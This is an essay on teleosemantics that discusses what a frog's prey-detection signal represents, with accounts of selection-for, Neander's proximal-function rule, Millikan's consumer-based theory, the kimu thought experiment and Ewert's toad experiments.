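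Fodor later objected that it is just as hard to say which problems an animal has. Squirrels have the problem of getting up trees and moles don't, but he asked why we shouldn't say that moles have it too and solve it by staying underground. He also doubted that anyone would have guessed that spinning a web solved a problem if there had never been any spiders. These objections are less damaging than Fodor thought, since one can say what burrowing did for moles without first listing their problems. Still, Shapiro's argument shows at most that foraging theorists need to talk about food; someone studying the frog's retina needs to talk about small dark shapes.

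### The slide towards fitness

Richard Goode and Paul Griffiths argued in 1995 that this kind of reasoning leads to an absurd conclusion. If flies had not increased the fitness of frogs that ate them, there would have been no selection for catching flies, and frogs would have evolved to catch whatever did increase their fitness. The same argument applies to food, and to whichever proteins in the food benefit the frog. This reasoning therefore implies that the mechanism is for detecting "fitness-enhancing things". Artiga points out that one could say the same of any inner signal that evolved by natural selection, so all such signals would have the same content.

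The absurdity also arises for traits other than signals, as Goode and Griffiths showed with the polar bear's coat. A thick coat is both warm and heavy. Selection would have favoured a coat that was warm but not heavy, but not one that was heavy but not warm. So there was selection for warmth and not for weight, which is the right answer. The same reasoning fails when it compares being warm with enhancing fitness. A coat that enhanced fitness without being warm would have spread, but a warm coat that did nothing for fitness would not, so there was supposedly selection for enhancing fitness and not for warmth. But there clearly was selection for warmth, since warmth was how the coat enhanced fitness.

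They argued that the test works only for properties that compete to explain the same thing. Warmth and weight compete, but warmth and fitness don't, because they belong to explanations at different levels. Artiga illustrates this with a toy that uses a light sensor to let only red balls reach the bottom. We can say both that the toy selects for colour, as opposed to size, and that it selects for redness, as opposed to blueness. It would be silly to ask which of these is the real answer.

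Goode and Griffiths thought that several descriptions of what the frog detects could all be right. A population geneticist might say that it detects things that enhance its fitness, an ecologist that it detects flies, and a neuroanatomist that it detects small dark moving things. Goode and Griffiths concluded that this is a real indeterminacy, "but a harmless one".

Artiga objects that on this view the content of the frog's signal depends on what the observer wants to explain, so the view can't be part of a theory that explains content without appealing to minds. This seems a little unfair, because Goode and Griffiths could say that all three descriptions are true regardless of who is looking, and that a scientist's purposes only affect which is worth mentioning. They would still have to explain how a signal set off by a pellet can be both mistaken and correct, as it would be if the frog's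 signal stands for flies and also for small dark moving things.

### Did both sides misuse Sober's distinction?

Artiga's main argument, in 2011, was that both sides had misunderstood the test. He starts with properties at different levels, such as redness and colour. The test fails for these because a ball can't be red without being coloured, so it makes no sense to ask whether such a ball would have reached the bottom. But there can be a warm coat that does nothing for fitness, or a fly that isn't food, or food that isn't small and dark. One can imagine each of these properties without the others, so they aren't different levels of the same thing, and Goode and Griffiths haven't shown what is wrong with applying the test to them.

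This is more convincing for the frog than for the bear. As Artiga explains, Sober's test changes one property of a thing and leaves its surroundings alone. In the Arctic as it was, it is hard to see how a warm coat could have failed to help a bear unless something else about the coat was wrong. Warmth and fitness therefore look rather more like redness and colour than Artiga allows. Being a fly and being a small dark thing are not related in this way, since a pale fly is still a fly in any surroundings.

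Artiga then turns to Sterelny, Millikan and the others. When we imagine the bear's coat being warm but not heavy, we ask whether bears would still have ended up with it. If flies looked like red triangles, frogs with the actual mechanism would have starved, since it responds to small dark things. So we ask which mechanism frogs would have had instead. This changes the frog as well as the fly, and we can no longer use it to find out what caused the actual mechanism to spread.

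Asking what would have evolved instead also makes the frog's function depend on things that seem irrelevant. Suppose that certain proteins are what make flies nourishing, and imagine flies without them. Frogs might have switched to some other animal that contained these proteins, in which case, by the reasoning above, their signal stands for the proteins. But if all the other animals with these proteins were poisonous, too fast, or too big to swallow, it might have been easier for frogs to keep eating flies and adapt to digesting something else in them. In that case the signal stands for flies. Artiga finds it incredible that what a frog's signal stands for today should depend on how hard it would have been for frogs to catch some other animal, whether or not we can find out what would have happened. This seems right, and it is a good reason to stop asking the question.

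One can still run Sober's original test on the frog by holding the mechanism fixed, changing one property of its targets at a time, and asking whether the mechanism would have spread.

| What passes the ancestral frogs | Would the mechanism have spread? |
|---|---|
| Flies that are small, dark and moving, but not nutritious | No |
| Flies that are nutritious, but pale and motionless | No |
| Small, dark, moving, nutritious things that aren't flies | Yes |

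Artiga says that changing any of the properties would have led to the frogs' extinction or to a different mechanism, and concludes that all of them were causes. The last row suggests that one of them wasn't. Frogs would have done just as well on equally nourishing beetles that looked the same in flight. So being nutritious, small, dark and moving made a difference, but being a fly, the description most people find natural, apparently didn't.

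This does not quite make "fly" a by-product, like thumping. Suppose a ball 9 millimetres across drops through a 10-millimetre hole. A ball 8 millimetres across would have dropped too, but it would be odd to conclude that the first ball's being 9 millimetres across had nothing to do with its fall. Being that size was its way of being small enough. Similarly, the food that kept ancestral frogs alive was the flesh of flies, and being a fly was the prey's way of being nutritious. Goode and Griffiths have a point after all, since "fly" looks like a more specific version of the explanation that mentions food rather than a rival to it.

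### What the causal reply removes

A selection history can leave a function open in four ways, and the causal reply deals with part of one, the problem of co-extensive properties. It excludes any property that merely accompanied the ones that caused the trait to be selected. If all the flies in a frog's valley had hatched in the same pond, "things from that pond" would have fitted the frog's prey perfectly, but where the flies hatched would have made no difference to the frog's eye or gut. The frog's snap therefore wouldn't have been for catching things from that pond. Fodor was wrong to think that co-extension by itself leaves the function open.

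This distinction doesn't decide between "small, dark and moving" and "nutritious", because both properties were causes. The philosopher Nicholas Agar therefore proposed in 1993 that the signal stands for small, dark, moving *food*, to include everything about the prey that was causally responsible. Responding to a pellet would then be a mistake, as would trying to eat the experimenter's hand. But the prey also had to be within reach and free of poison, so this proposal faces the output problem that Martínez described.

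Separating causes from by-products also doesn't settle how generally to describe the function. Every hawk is a bird, so we can't ask how mice would have fared if the hawks that hunted them had not been birds. Imagining a noisy falcon in the hawk's place only shows that something else could have filled the hawk's role, as the beetles could have filled the flies'.

The fly and its image on the retina are both links in the chain of causes that leads to the frog's meal, and neither is a by-product of the other. The frog would have ignored flies that cast no such image, and snapping would have been wasted effort if the images had not come from something edible.

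The same is true of a chain of effects. It would be a mistake to ask whether the antelope's altered haemoglobin really spread because of the extra oxygen or because of the richer pasture, since one led to the other. Once the idle properties are excluded, the frog's remaining problem has the same form, because the frog got food by detecting small, dark, moving things.

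## Is a trait's function its most immediate selected effect?

In 1995 Neander proposed choosing among a trait's effects by using their order, which the word "by" shows. The frog gets food by catching small, dark, moving things, but it doesn't catch them by getting food. Likewise, the antelope reached richer pasture by taking up more oxygen, and not the other way round.

### Neander's rule

For any effect for which selection favoured a trait, we can ask how the trait produces it. The heart helps an animal survive by circulating blood, and it circulates blood by pumping. The questions stop there, because the heart doesn't seem to pump by doing some further thing. Neander's rule, in words that Winning quotes, is to give priority to the description at "the lowest level in the analysis", which for the heart is pumping.

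Philosophers call the effects near the bottom of such a chain *proximal* and the later ones *distal*. *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* (Fresco, Artiga and Wolf 2024) notes that these terms are relative. It starts the heart's chain a step lower, with rhythmic expansion and contraction, and puts pumping one step up. Fagerberg and Garson consider a similar worry about the heart's valves and chambers. They answer that the heart pumps because of what its parts do, but those are activities of the parts, so the heart isn't pumping *by* doing something else. This answers the worry about the valves and chambers but not the one about beating, because the whole heart beats. The difference between beating and pumping matters when there is no blood to pump, since the heart can then beat without pumping.

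Neander didn't deny that the later effects were functions too. She wanted a way to settle conflicts among them, as with the mammal with blocked Fallopian tubes, whose ovaries release eggs but can't bring about pregnancy. Neander's answer was that a part malfunctions only if it can't perform its lowest-level function, which she called its most specific one. (David Papineau later borrowed the term, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*.)

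Fagerberg and Garson think this is needlessly complicated. If the later effects never count when we decide whether a part is working, it would be simpler to call them benefits that usually follow when a part performs its function than to call them functions. On their view, a heart specialist is right to say that the heart is for pumping, and a lung specialist is wrong to say that it is for bringing nutrients to cells.

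### Finding the activity that belongs to one part

Garson had defended this stronger view in a book in 2019, where he worked down from the whole organism instead of up from the part. His procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Choose something the whole organism does, such as staying alive.
2. Divide it into the activities that make it possible, such as breathing, digesting, keeping warm and circulating the blood.
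3. Divide one of these in the same way. Circulation needs something to push the blood along and something to carry it.
4. Stop at an activity that belongs to a single part. Only the heart pushes the blood along.

A part's function is then whatever it contributed in the past to the system immediately around it, provided selection favoured the part for doing so. The heart's function is to pump blood, which is what it did for the circulatory system. Circulating the blood is a function of that whole system, and Fagerberg and Garson think people who call it the heart's function are confusing a part with the whole. Within the heart, a valve's function is likewise to stop blood from running backwards, which contributes to pumping.

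A trait can still have several functions if it belongs to several chains of effects. Some mammals have brownish-grey coats in summer and almost entirely white ones in winter. In some of these species, the white hairs have a different microscopic structure that traps more air. The winter coat hides the animal and keeps it warm, but it doesn't do one by doing the other, since a white coat could hide an animal while letting it freeze.

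The rule picks out one function from each chain, but it may not be the one we expect. The coat hides the animal by reflecting light in a certain way and keeps it warm by trapping air. Strictly, then, the coat's functions are to reflect light that way and to trap air, and camouflage and warmth are benefits.

### Three arguments for the rule

Fagerberg and Garson begin with the observation that different parts of a body are supposed to do different things. If keeping the animal alive were a function of the heart, it would also be a function of the liver and the lungs, and all three organs would have the same function. They conclude that functions can't be distal. (Two kidneys do share a function, but they are two examples of the same kind of part.)

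This shows that survival isn't the heart's distinctive contribution, but the heart may still share functions with other organs. A goalkeeper and a striker have different jobs, and both are also there to win the match. One could reply that winning is the team's job and not the player's, but someone who believes in distal functions won't accept that without further argument.

Their next argument, taken from the philosopher David Buller, is about repairs. If the function of every component in your car's engine is to make the car go, then when the engine won't run, every component is failing, and you have no reason to replace one rather than another. But a mechanic who replaced the crankshaft when something else was broken would be wasting your money. Garson had made the same point about people. If you can't breathe properly because of a broken rib, a doctor should treat the rib, not your lungs.

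The last argument should appeal most to people who define disease as a failure of biological function. Their definition is attractive partly because it limits what a society can call an illness. John Matthewson and Paul Griffiths, who favour such a definition, mention the Soviet psychiatrists who diagnosed political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia". But if reproduction is one of the heart's functions, an animal that can't find a mate has a diseased heart and, by the same reasoning, diseased lungs and a diseased liver.

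Fagerberg and Garson think that Matthewson and Griffiths themselves run into this trouble with their example of the male European glow-worm, which finds females by the light they give off. Even dim artificial light makes this harder, so males in towns often fail to find mates. Matthewson and Griffiths list this among the ways in which a trait can go wrong, apparently as a kind of dysfunction. Fagerberg and Garson answer that nothing is wrong with the glow-worm. They compare it to an airline passenger watching a frightening film. The passenger's amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, may have evolved partly because it helped animals run from danger. The passenger is strapped in and can't run, but that doesn't make the amygdala diseased. *A Domino Theory of Disease* develops an account of disease from the same distinction between proximal functions and distal effects.

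### Hearts, goslings and bacteria

When somebody is bleeding badly from an artery, the heart can keep beating while less and less blood circulates. The heart is then failing to perform its function if that function is to circulate blood, but not if it is just to beat. The second view fits what a surgeon would do, which is to repair the artery and leave the heart alone.

The rule also gives a sensible answer about goslings. For a few days after hatching, a gosling can form a lasting attachment to the first large moving object it sees, which it then follows. This object is normally its mother, but some goslings attached themselves to the boots of the zoologist Konrad Lorenz. The mechanism in their brains had recorded the first large moving object they saw, just as it did in their ancestors.

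Jerome Wakefield, who writes about the definition of mental disorder, doesn't think this settles the matter. He imagines a gosling that has attached itself to a porcupine. Even if placed next to its mother, it would go looking for the porcupine, so Wakefield concludes that something inside it is dysfunctional. Fagerberg and Garson ask which part that could be. The mechanism that forms the attachment seems fine, because it would have recorded the mother if she had appeared first. That leaves the record, an image of a porcupine somewhere in the gosling's brain. They compare the mechanism to a Polaroid camera, whose function is to make a picture of whatever is in front of it. On Millikan's theory, the product of such a mechanism gets its function from what the mechanism was supposed to do on that occasion. The function of the porcupine image would then be to make the gosling follow porcupines,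 which it does very well.

They add that the image can't have the distal function of helping the gosling follow its mother, because goslings don't follow their mothers by following porcupines. This seems hasty, since goslings usually do follow their mothers by following the first large thing they saw, and we can describe the image's function in those terms. Their remark about intuitions is more convincing. If a kind person had adopted the gosling and given it a long life, we would be less inclined to call anything inside it faulty, even though its brain would have worked the same way.

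Dretske's 1986 example involves bacteria with magnets inside them. Bazylinski and Frankel explain in *Magnetosome Formation in Prokaryotes* that these bacteria are mostly aquatic and swim along the lines of the earth's magnetic field. Each one contains a chain of tiny magnetic crystals, which turns the cell like a compass needle. The bacterium swims towards magnetic north or south, depending on its hemisphere, and so reaches water with less oxygen, where it thrives. An experimenter with a bar magnet can turn the bacterium round and send it into water with too much oxygen. Garson thinks the crystals are still performing their function, because they have lined the cell up with a magnetic field.

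| Case | Most immediate effect | Later effect | Is the part faulty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A heart beats while its owner bleeds | Achieved | Not achieved | No |
| A gosling's brain records a pair of boots | Achieved | Not achieved | No |
| A bacterium's crystals line up with a bar magnet | Achieved | Not achieved | No |
| A bacterium's crystals don't line up with any field | Not achieved | Not achieved | Yes |
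| A sound heart has too little blood to beat properly | Not achieved | Not achieved | No |

In the first four rows, the part is faulty exactly when it fails to produce its most immediate effect. The last row describes what may happen if the bleeding continues, and there the rule wrongly counts the heart as faulty. The heart can no longer beat as it should, but it would beat normally in a body with enough blood.

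### Can we diagnose a fault at any level?

Garson noticed this difficulty in 2019 and illustrated it with an unplugged toaster, which can't heat its coils but which nobody would send for repair. He therefore added the condition that a part malfunctions only if its own make-up prevents it from performing its function.

Fagerberg and Garson drop this condition and describe the function more carefully. The toaster's function, they say, is to heat its coils when somebody presses the lever *and* the toaster has electricity. An unplugged toaster is supposed to stay cold. Neander had called this kind of function, in which a part does something in response to something else, a *response function*. A part can fail to perform one only by not responding when it should or by responding when it shouldn't, as an unplugged toaster would if it heated up. The same approach seems to work for the heart, if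 its function is to beat when it has enough blood.

But both solutions work equally well for distal functions. Suppose the heart's function is to circulate blood. If a part malfunctions only when its own make-up causes it to fail, then the heart of a bleeding patient isn't malfunctioning. We get the same answer if the heart's function is to circulate blood when there is enough blood and the vessels are intact. Either way, we can get the right diagnosis without choosing the most immediate effect as the function.

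Defenders of the *selected-dispositions account* make this argument in a slightly different form. A disposition is a property that shows itself in certain conditions, as a sugar cube's solubility shows itself in water. On their account, a trait has the function of doing something if selection favoured it for being disposed to do that thing, and it is dysfunctional if it lacks that disposition. The bleeding patient's heart is still disposed to circulate blood, just as a dry sugar cube is still soluble. When a bar magnet is nearby, a bacterium's crystals are still disposed to lead it away from oxygen, because they would do so if someone took the magnet away. Broken crystals would lack both this disposition and the disposition to line up with the earth's field.

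This removes much of the reason for Neander's rule. The ovaries in her example are disposed to contribute to pregnancy, and would do so if the tubes were open. So we can say that the ovaries are for producing pregnancies without calling them faulty. A mechanic can find the fault in an engine the same way, by asking which component would still fail if the others were working.

The method works even when two faults hide each other's effects. Suppose one gland's hormone increases the production of insulin, and another's stops cells from taking insulin in. If both glands stop working, less insulin is available but more of it gets into the cells, so the patient may notice little difference. Both glands are still faulty, because neither would do its job in an otherwise normal body.

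Looking only at the most immediate effect can also make us miss a fault. If a heart valve leaks, the heart may beat with a normal rhythm while some of the blood runs backwards. If the heart's function were only to beat, this heart would be doing its job. We could say instead that its function is to pump, but then a heart with no blood to pump would be failing, unless we add a condition about the blood supply. Once we add such conditions, it is hard to see why we shouldn't add similar ones and say that the heart's function is to circulate blood.

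The selected-dispositions account has an advantage in cases of partial failure because dispositions come in degrees. A swollen nose warms and moistens the air less well than a normal one. If past noses did this reliably in most circumstances, we can judge how far the swollen nose falls short of their reliability.

The account's treatment of changed surroundings is less attractive. Suppose biting flies evolve so that stripes no longer bother them. On this account, zebras' stripes would lose their disposition to deter flies, because a stable feature of the surroundings had changed. They would therefore be dysfunctional, even though the stripes themselves were the same as before. Defenders of the account call this a *contextual* dysfunction and distinguish it from a defect in the trait. The distinction is coherent, but only a defect is a malfunction in the usual sense, and the glow-worm in the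 town seems to be in the same position as the zebra. For deciding what is diseased, Fagerberg and Garson's judgement about the glow-worm looks better.

### What biologists call functions

Biologists often describe functions in distal terms. Zoologists have suggested that a zebra's stripes are for camouflage, confusing predators, keeping cool or deterring flies. None of these is the most immediate effect of stripes, which is to reflect light in a certain pattern. Similarly, a sparrow's beak breaks things up and a pelican's scoops things up, but a biologist comparing them may say that both are for getting food.

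Fagerberg and Garson reply to the charge that they are changing the meaning of "function" by saying that such statements are often shorthand. A motor neuron makes a muscle contract by releasing the chemical acetylcholine. Physiologists may say that the neuron's function is to contract the muscle. Taken literally, this is false, but we can read it as short for saying that the neuron's function is to release acetylcholine, and that this is useful because it makes the muscle contract. They think this also explains why people rarely make the opposite mistake. Nobody says that the function of the whole muscular system is to release acetylcholine, because that wouldn't be a useful abbreviation of anything.

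They accept that ecologists may be using "function" in another sense when they say that predators have the function of limiting the numbers of their prey. In any case, they regard their theory as a description of something in the world, so it doesn't have to match everything biologists say. This is reasonable, but it makes it harder for them to rely on Neander's observation that biologists don't call the ovaries faulty when the tubes are blocked.

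The shorthand reply works well for the neuron, since physiologists know about both steps and accept a mention of either. It is less convincing for the zebra. Someone who thinks that stripes hide zebras and someone who thinks that they deter flies can agree that stripes reflect light in a pattern. Under the rule, they would then agree about what stripes are for and disagree only about why that is useful. Most zoologists would probably say that the two disagree about the function.

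There is also disagreement about the heart, which is supposed to be the rule's best example. *Rethinking Biological Functions* defends a different theory, on which functions are regular contributions to an organism's goals, and gives the heart's function as circulating the blood rather than merely contracting.

### What the rule makes of the frog

To apply the rule to the frog, we have to say which part of the frog we mean. The mechanism that launches the tongue has the function of launching it when the right signal arrives. Catching something takes the eyes, brain and tongue together, and getting nourishment from it also takes a gut. Fagerberg and Garson's reasoning excludes "getting food" as the function of the snap because that takes a larger system.

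That leaves flies and small dark moving things. The frog detects flies by detecting small dark moving things, and not the reverse, so the rule favours small dark moving things. Neander's later theory of content leads to a similar answer. If the prey detector's response function is to signal when such a thing goes by, the detector is working in a frog that snaps at pellets. A damaged detector can fail in both of the ways a response function can, by missing a passing fly or by making the frog snap at an experimenter's hand. This matches our judgements about which frogs are healthy.

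But as the selected-dispositions account shows, we can make the same judgements if the detector's function is to find flies. A healthy detector is still disposed to find flies for the frog in a normal habitat, even when someone is flicking pellets. The descriptions still differ on whether a healthy frog can make a mistake, and the rule implies that it can't, at least about pellets.

It is also unclear why the rule should stop at small dark moving things, since the chain of causes continues through the retina and the optic nerve. If we consider the brain cells alone, their most immediate job is to fire when certain nerve fibres fire. Fagerberg and Garson could accept this and say that the eyes and brain together have the job of spotting things in the outside world. This result is more awkward for someone who wants the function of those cells to determine what their signals stand for, because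 the signals would then stand for activity in the optic nerve.

### Why the rule doesn't fix the level of generality

We can use the rule to decide between two descriptions only if one is a means to the other, which is why Winning thinks it can't help with the mice and the hawks. It can't help with the frog either, because a frog that catches a fly has already caught an insect and an animal, and these are not further effects of catching the fly.

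Even the most immediate effect can have several descriptions. When a bacterium's crystals turn the cell, they line it up with the earth's magnetic field, with a field about as strong as the earth's, and with a magnetic field. Garson's verdict on the bar magnet depends on choosing a description that covers bar magnets. He might say that the crystals follow the earth's field by following whatever field surrounds them, which would let the rule exclude "the earth's magnetic field". But if the bar magnet is much stronger than any field the bacterium's ancestors met, we still have to choose between "a magnetic field" and "a field about as strong as the earth's", and the rule doesn't help because neither is a means to the other.

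Fresco and colleagues discuss an electronic circuit whose most immediate effects similarly don't determine what it computes. The circuit has two inputs and one output, each between 1 and 6 volts. The output is low (1–2 volts) if both inputs are low, high (5–6 volts) if both are high, and medium (3–4 volts) otherwise. If we count medium voltages as high, the output is high whenever at least one input is, so the circuit computes "or". If we count medium voltages as low, the output is high only when both inputs are, so it computes "and". We could also keep all three levels separate. The circuit moves a robotic arm, but the arm's movements are the same however we group the voltages. Fresco and colleagues conclude that we sometimes have to look at such a system's more distal functions to find out what it computes, which is the opposite of Neander's rule.

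## Does the frog's signal stand for what feeds it or for what it can detect?

A frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things by producing a signal in the brain, and the machinery that aims and launches the tongue acts on that signal. But launching the tongue helped ancestral frogs only when there was something edible to catch.

Two leading attempts to find a single content for the signal reach different answers. Millikan holds that the signal stands for what the mechanism that acts on it needed in order to succeed, which she says is food. Neander, in work later than her lowest-level rule, holds that it stands for what selection favoured the visual system for responding to, which she says is something small, dark and moving. Both think that functions are selected effects, and they could agree on every detail of how frogs evolved while still disagreeing about what the signal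 stands for.

### Starting from the consumer

Millikan calls the two mechanisms the *producer* and the *consumer* of a signal. Natural selection or learning must have fitted them to work together, but they don't have to belong to the same animal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her theory with a beaver that slaps the water with its tail when it senses danger, which makes other beavers dive for cover. Diving is useful if there is danger nearby and otherwise wastes energy, so a splash stands for danger at that place and time.

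A honey bee's waggle dance stands for something more detailed than the frog's signal does. The direction and length of one part of the dance affect which way other bees fly and how far, and the bees benefit from the flight only if there is nectar where they end up. Each dance therefore stands for nectar in a certain direction and at a certain distance. If the dance changes, its content changes in a regular way, following what Millikan calls a mapping rule.

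Millikan calls danger a *Normal condition* for the success of diving. In her capitalized sense of the word, a Normal condition may be rare. Most sperm never meet an egg, but any explanation of how sperm have performed their function includes meeting one. Similarly, splashes could stand for danger even if most were false alarms.

For the frog, Millikan's method goes like this:

1. Find the consumer of the signal, which is the machinery that aims and launches the tongue.
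2. Ask what this machinery did for ancestral frogs that caused selection to preserve it. It got them food.
3. Consider only the occasions on which it got them food, and ask what the signal had to correspond to for this to happen.
4. There had to be food where the frog snapped, so that is what the signal stands for.

On this theory, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, which Neander wrote, argues that step 1 leaves the same problem unsolved for the tongue machinery. One could say that this machinery is for turning the frog towards food, or towards small dark moving things. The question about Normal conditions in step 3 favours food, since turning towards a small dark thing would not have helped a frog if the thing had been inedible.

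Step 3 also seems to exclude light and retinal images, because neither of them feeds a frog. One might object that a frog can't catch a fly without seeing it, so the right image was as necessary as the fly. Artiga answers that we should take the signal as given and ask what *else* had to be true for the consumer to succeed. The image helps only by causing the signal, so once the signal has occurred, the image is no longer needed. If the signal occurred by chance just as a fly came within reach, the frog would still get its meal.

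The theory also gives a definite answer for the bacteria that steer by magnetic crystals. Millikan says that the bacterium's other mechanisms needed the crystals to point towards water with less oxygen, so the signal is false when an experimenter uses a bar magnet to send the bacterium the wrong way. This is compatible with Garson's claim that the crystals are working properly, because a sound mechanism can produce a false signal.

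### Oxygen, infected flies and crows

Ancestral frogs needed oxygen and roughly the usual gravity, as well as food, to benefit from a snap, but it would be absurd to conclude that the frog's signal also stands for oxygen and gravity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Nicholas Shea and Bergman suggest excluding such conditions by counting only those specific to the signal, meaning conditions that are neither required nor Normally present when the signal is absent. Oxygen surrounds the frog whether or not it is signalling, so oxygen is not part of the content.

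Richard Hall raised a harder problem in 1990. An infected fly may kill a frog that eats it, and a crow standing nearby may eat the frog. Neander argued that Millikan's theory therefore makes the frog's signal stand for something like "food that is not infected, when no crow is standing by", plus a clause for everything else that could go wrong.

Shea and Bergman's restriction seems to exclude the absence of crows from what the signal stands for. Crows are usually absent whether or not the frog has noticed a fly, so their absence is a background condition, like oxygen. The restriction does not exclude the fly's being uninfected, because when there is no fly there is no uninfected fly either.

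Millikan's own reply to both cases is that the signal could have such a specific content only if the frog's visual system had the function of producing signals that matched that content. For the system to have that function, something in the frog's eye would have to carry the information that the food was uninfected and that no crow was near, and nothing there does.

Whether this works depends on what it means to carry information. Suppose again that 90 of every 100 small dark things that pass a frog are flies, and that 9 of the flies are infected. When the frog signals, the chance that a fly is present is 90 per cent, and the chance that an uninfected fly is present is 81 per cent. Both chances are far higher than when nothing is passing. So if the image on the retina carries information about whatever it makes more probable, it carries information about uninfected flies as well as about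 flies. Millikan could adopt a stricter standard, on which the image carries information about infection only if it differs between infected and uninfected flies. But the image doesn't differ between flies and pellets either, so by that standard it carries no information about food. She needs a notion of information on which the image carries information about food but not about the absence of infection, and it isn't obvious what that would be.

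Millikan's reply also makes what the signal stands for depend partly on its producer. She rejects many readers' interpretation that only the consumer matters, and her recent work puts more weight on producers. But the more the frog's eye limits what the signal can stand for, the closer her theory comes to Neander's.

Other properties besides infection could also be part of the content. Millikan derives the content from the least detailed explanation of how the consumer succeeded, which is supposed to leave out background conditions such as gravity. But Artiga points out that even a brief explanation of a dragonfly's success seems to have to mention that mosquitoes were nutritious, small enough and free of poison.

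Millikan may not need to exclude every alternative. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2021), she accepts that there is often some indeterminacy about what selection has favoured a thing for, but describes it as "local, not holistic". She thinks most of nature's purposes are definite within fairly narrow limits. On this view, it could be unsettled whether the frog's signal stands for food or for uninfected food, but quite certain that it doesn't stand for light, oxygen or shadows.

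### The kimu

Paul Pietroski objected in 1992 that Millikan's theory can get the content completely wrong. He imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a mechanism that produces brain state B in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn. The kimu on the hill escape them, and the mutation spreads for this reason alone.

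Climbing the hill helped the kimu because there were no snorf at the top, while seeing red did them no good in itself. By Millikan's method, then, B stands for the absence of snorf, and nothing in a kimu's brain stands for red. This conflicts with the natural description, which is that B stands for red and these kimu like looking at red things.

Pietroski thought one could test this. If somebody planted a red flag among a group of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. Today's kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one.

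Millikan accepts the conclusion that Pietroski finds incredible. She agrees that B stands for something like "fewer snorf this way", and says we shouldn't confuse what a signal stands for with what causes it. A tortoise can't see that its food is nutritious, so she asks how it could ever think there was chow in a certain direction if a signal could stand only for properties that affect the senses.

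The tortoise shows that the general point is at least plausible. But the tortoise walks to the chow and eats it, whereas a kimu at the top of the hill has met only red things and may never meet a snorf. This difference is probably why "chow this way" sounds more natural than "fewer snorf this way". The difference is irrelevant on Millikan's theory, because all that matters in either case is what made the behaviour useful to ancestors.

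Carolyn Price, whose theory resembles Millikan's, defends the same verdict for another reason. She thinks the point of saying what an animal represents is to make sense of its behaviour, and that avoiding snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing something red. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, people do climb hills to watch the sunrise, and it is hard to see how a wish to avoid snorf makes sense of a kimu that trots up to a red flag with snorf all around it. We would have to add that the kimu can't help misjudging where the snorf are whenever there is red nearby, and it is simpler to say that it likes red.

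One can also doubt that perception scientists are trying to show that behaviour is reasonable. Neander and Peter Schulte have argued that Millikan's theory fits badly with mainstream theories of vision. On those theories, a visual system first represents an object's surface features, such as its shape and colour, and only then any deeper properties that matter to survival. Millikan's method can imply that an animal represents the deeper property and no surface features. The trouble may extend to signals between animals. *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, a forthcoming article that builds on Millikan's framework, cites Neander and Pietroski in support of the view that her theory is inadequate by itself for these signals.

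### What the frog's eye could be selected for

Neander argues that selection can favour a mechanism for being sensitive to something only if some animals had that sensitivity. No frog's eye has responded to nutrition. If we removed the nutrients from a fly without changing its appearance, the frog would still signal, and if we made the fly large and motionless but kept the nutrients, the frog would not. So selection can't have favoured the frog's visual system for responding to food, even though food made responding to small dark things worthwhile.

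In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia gives, and leaving aside a further requirement about similarities among signals, her theory applies to a perceptual signal R that a system S produces. R stands for C, and not for some more proximal thing P, if:

1. selection favoured S for producing R in response to C; and
2. if selection favoured S for producing R in response to both C and P, it favoured the response to P because this was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

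For the frog, C is a small, dark, moving thing and P is the image on its retina. The frog responds to things in front of it by responding to their images, but not the other way around. Condition 2 therefore excludes the image, and the reflected light for the same reason.

Neander applies condition 1 first. Otherwise one might argue that responding to small dark things was itself a means of responding to food, and so reach Millikan's answer. Condition 1 rules out food before condition 2 is applied, because the frog's eye doesn't respond to food. It rules out the absence of infection and the absence of snorf in the same way, which leaves the kimu's state B standing for red.

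Neander's lowest-level rule picked out the means rather than the end, and when applied to brain cells alone it picked out the optic nerve. Condition 2 instead picks out the end, as long as the system can respond to it. Price and Artiga have questioned whether this condition is consistent with the basic idea behind her theory. Schulte thinks it is, but that it gives the wrong contents in some imaginary cases and probably some real ones, including cases of smell.

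In Schulte's example, toads need potassium and snap at insects that potassium has turned red. Because potassium causes the redness, the toads respond to potassium by responding to redness. Neander's conditions therefore seem to imply that the toads' signal stands for potassium. If the insects had been red for some unrelated reason, the signal would have stood only for redness, although the toads would have seen and eaten exactly the same things. It is odd for the signal's content to depend on why the insects are red.

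### Moving bars and squares

Much of Neander's evidence comes from Ewert's experiments on common toads. Ewert put a toad in a small glass cylinder and moved a piece of card around the outside. If the toad took the card for prey, it kept turning to face it, so the rate of turning was a measure of how prey-like the card was. By changing the card one feature at a time, Ewert found that:

- Small squares made toads turn, but toads avoided large moving objects.
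- A bar moving in the direction of its length made them turn more often the longer it was, up to a point.
- An upright bar moving sideways hardly ever made them turn, and it did worse the taller it was.
- Adding upright pieces to a lengthwise bar made it much less effective.

The toad's response depends on how the bar is oriented relative to the direction the bar is moving, not on whether it is horizontal. A toad will treat a millipede as prey whether the millipede is crossing the ground or climbing a blade of grass. Toads also distinguish the two kinds of bar equally well when the bars are white on a black background, so "dark" is the least accurate part of the philosophers' phrase, at least for toads.

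Scientists call the tectal cells that share this preference T5-2 cells. In recordings from freely moving toads, the cells' firing rate rose to a peak just before the toad turned towards its prey. Toads that had eaten their fill did not hunt, and their recordings showed no such peak.

Neander (2015), in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, uses these cells to show how the rival contents differ. The cells respond to things such as crickets, millipedes and, in a large toad, small frogs and mice, as long as they move in a worm-like way. A real worm is not worm-like in this sense if somebody stuns it, strings it up and moves it sideways. A healthy toad's cells don't respond strongly to food presented this way, but a brain-damaged toad's may.

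| What makes the cells fire | If the signal stands for food | If it stands for something worm-like |
|---|---|---|
| A millipede walks past a healthy toad | Correct | Correct |
| A strip of card moves lengthwise past a healthy toad | Mistaken | Correct |
| A stunned cricket moves sideways past a brain-damaged toad | Correct | Mistaken |

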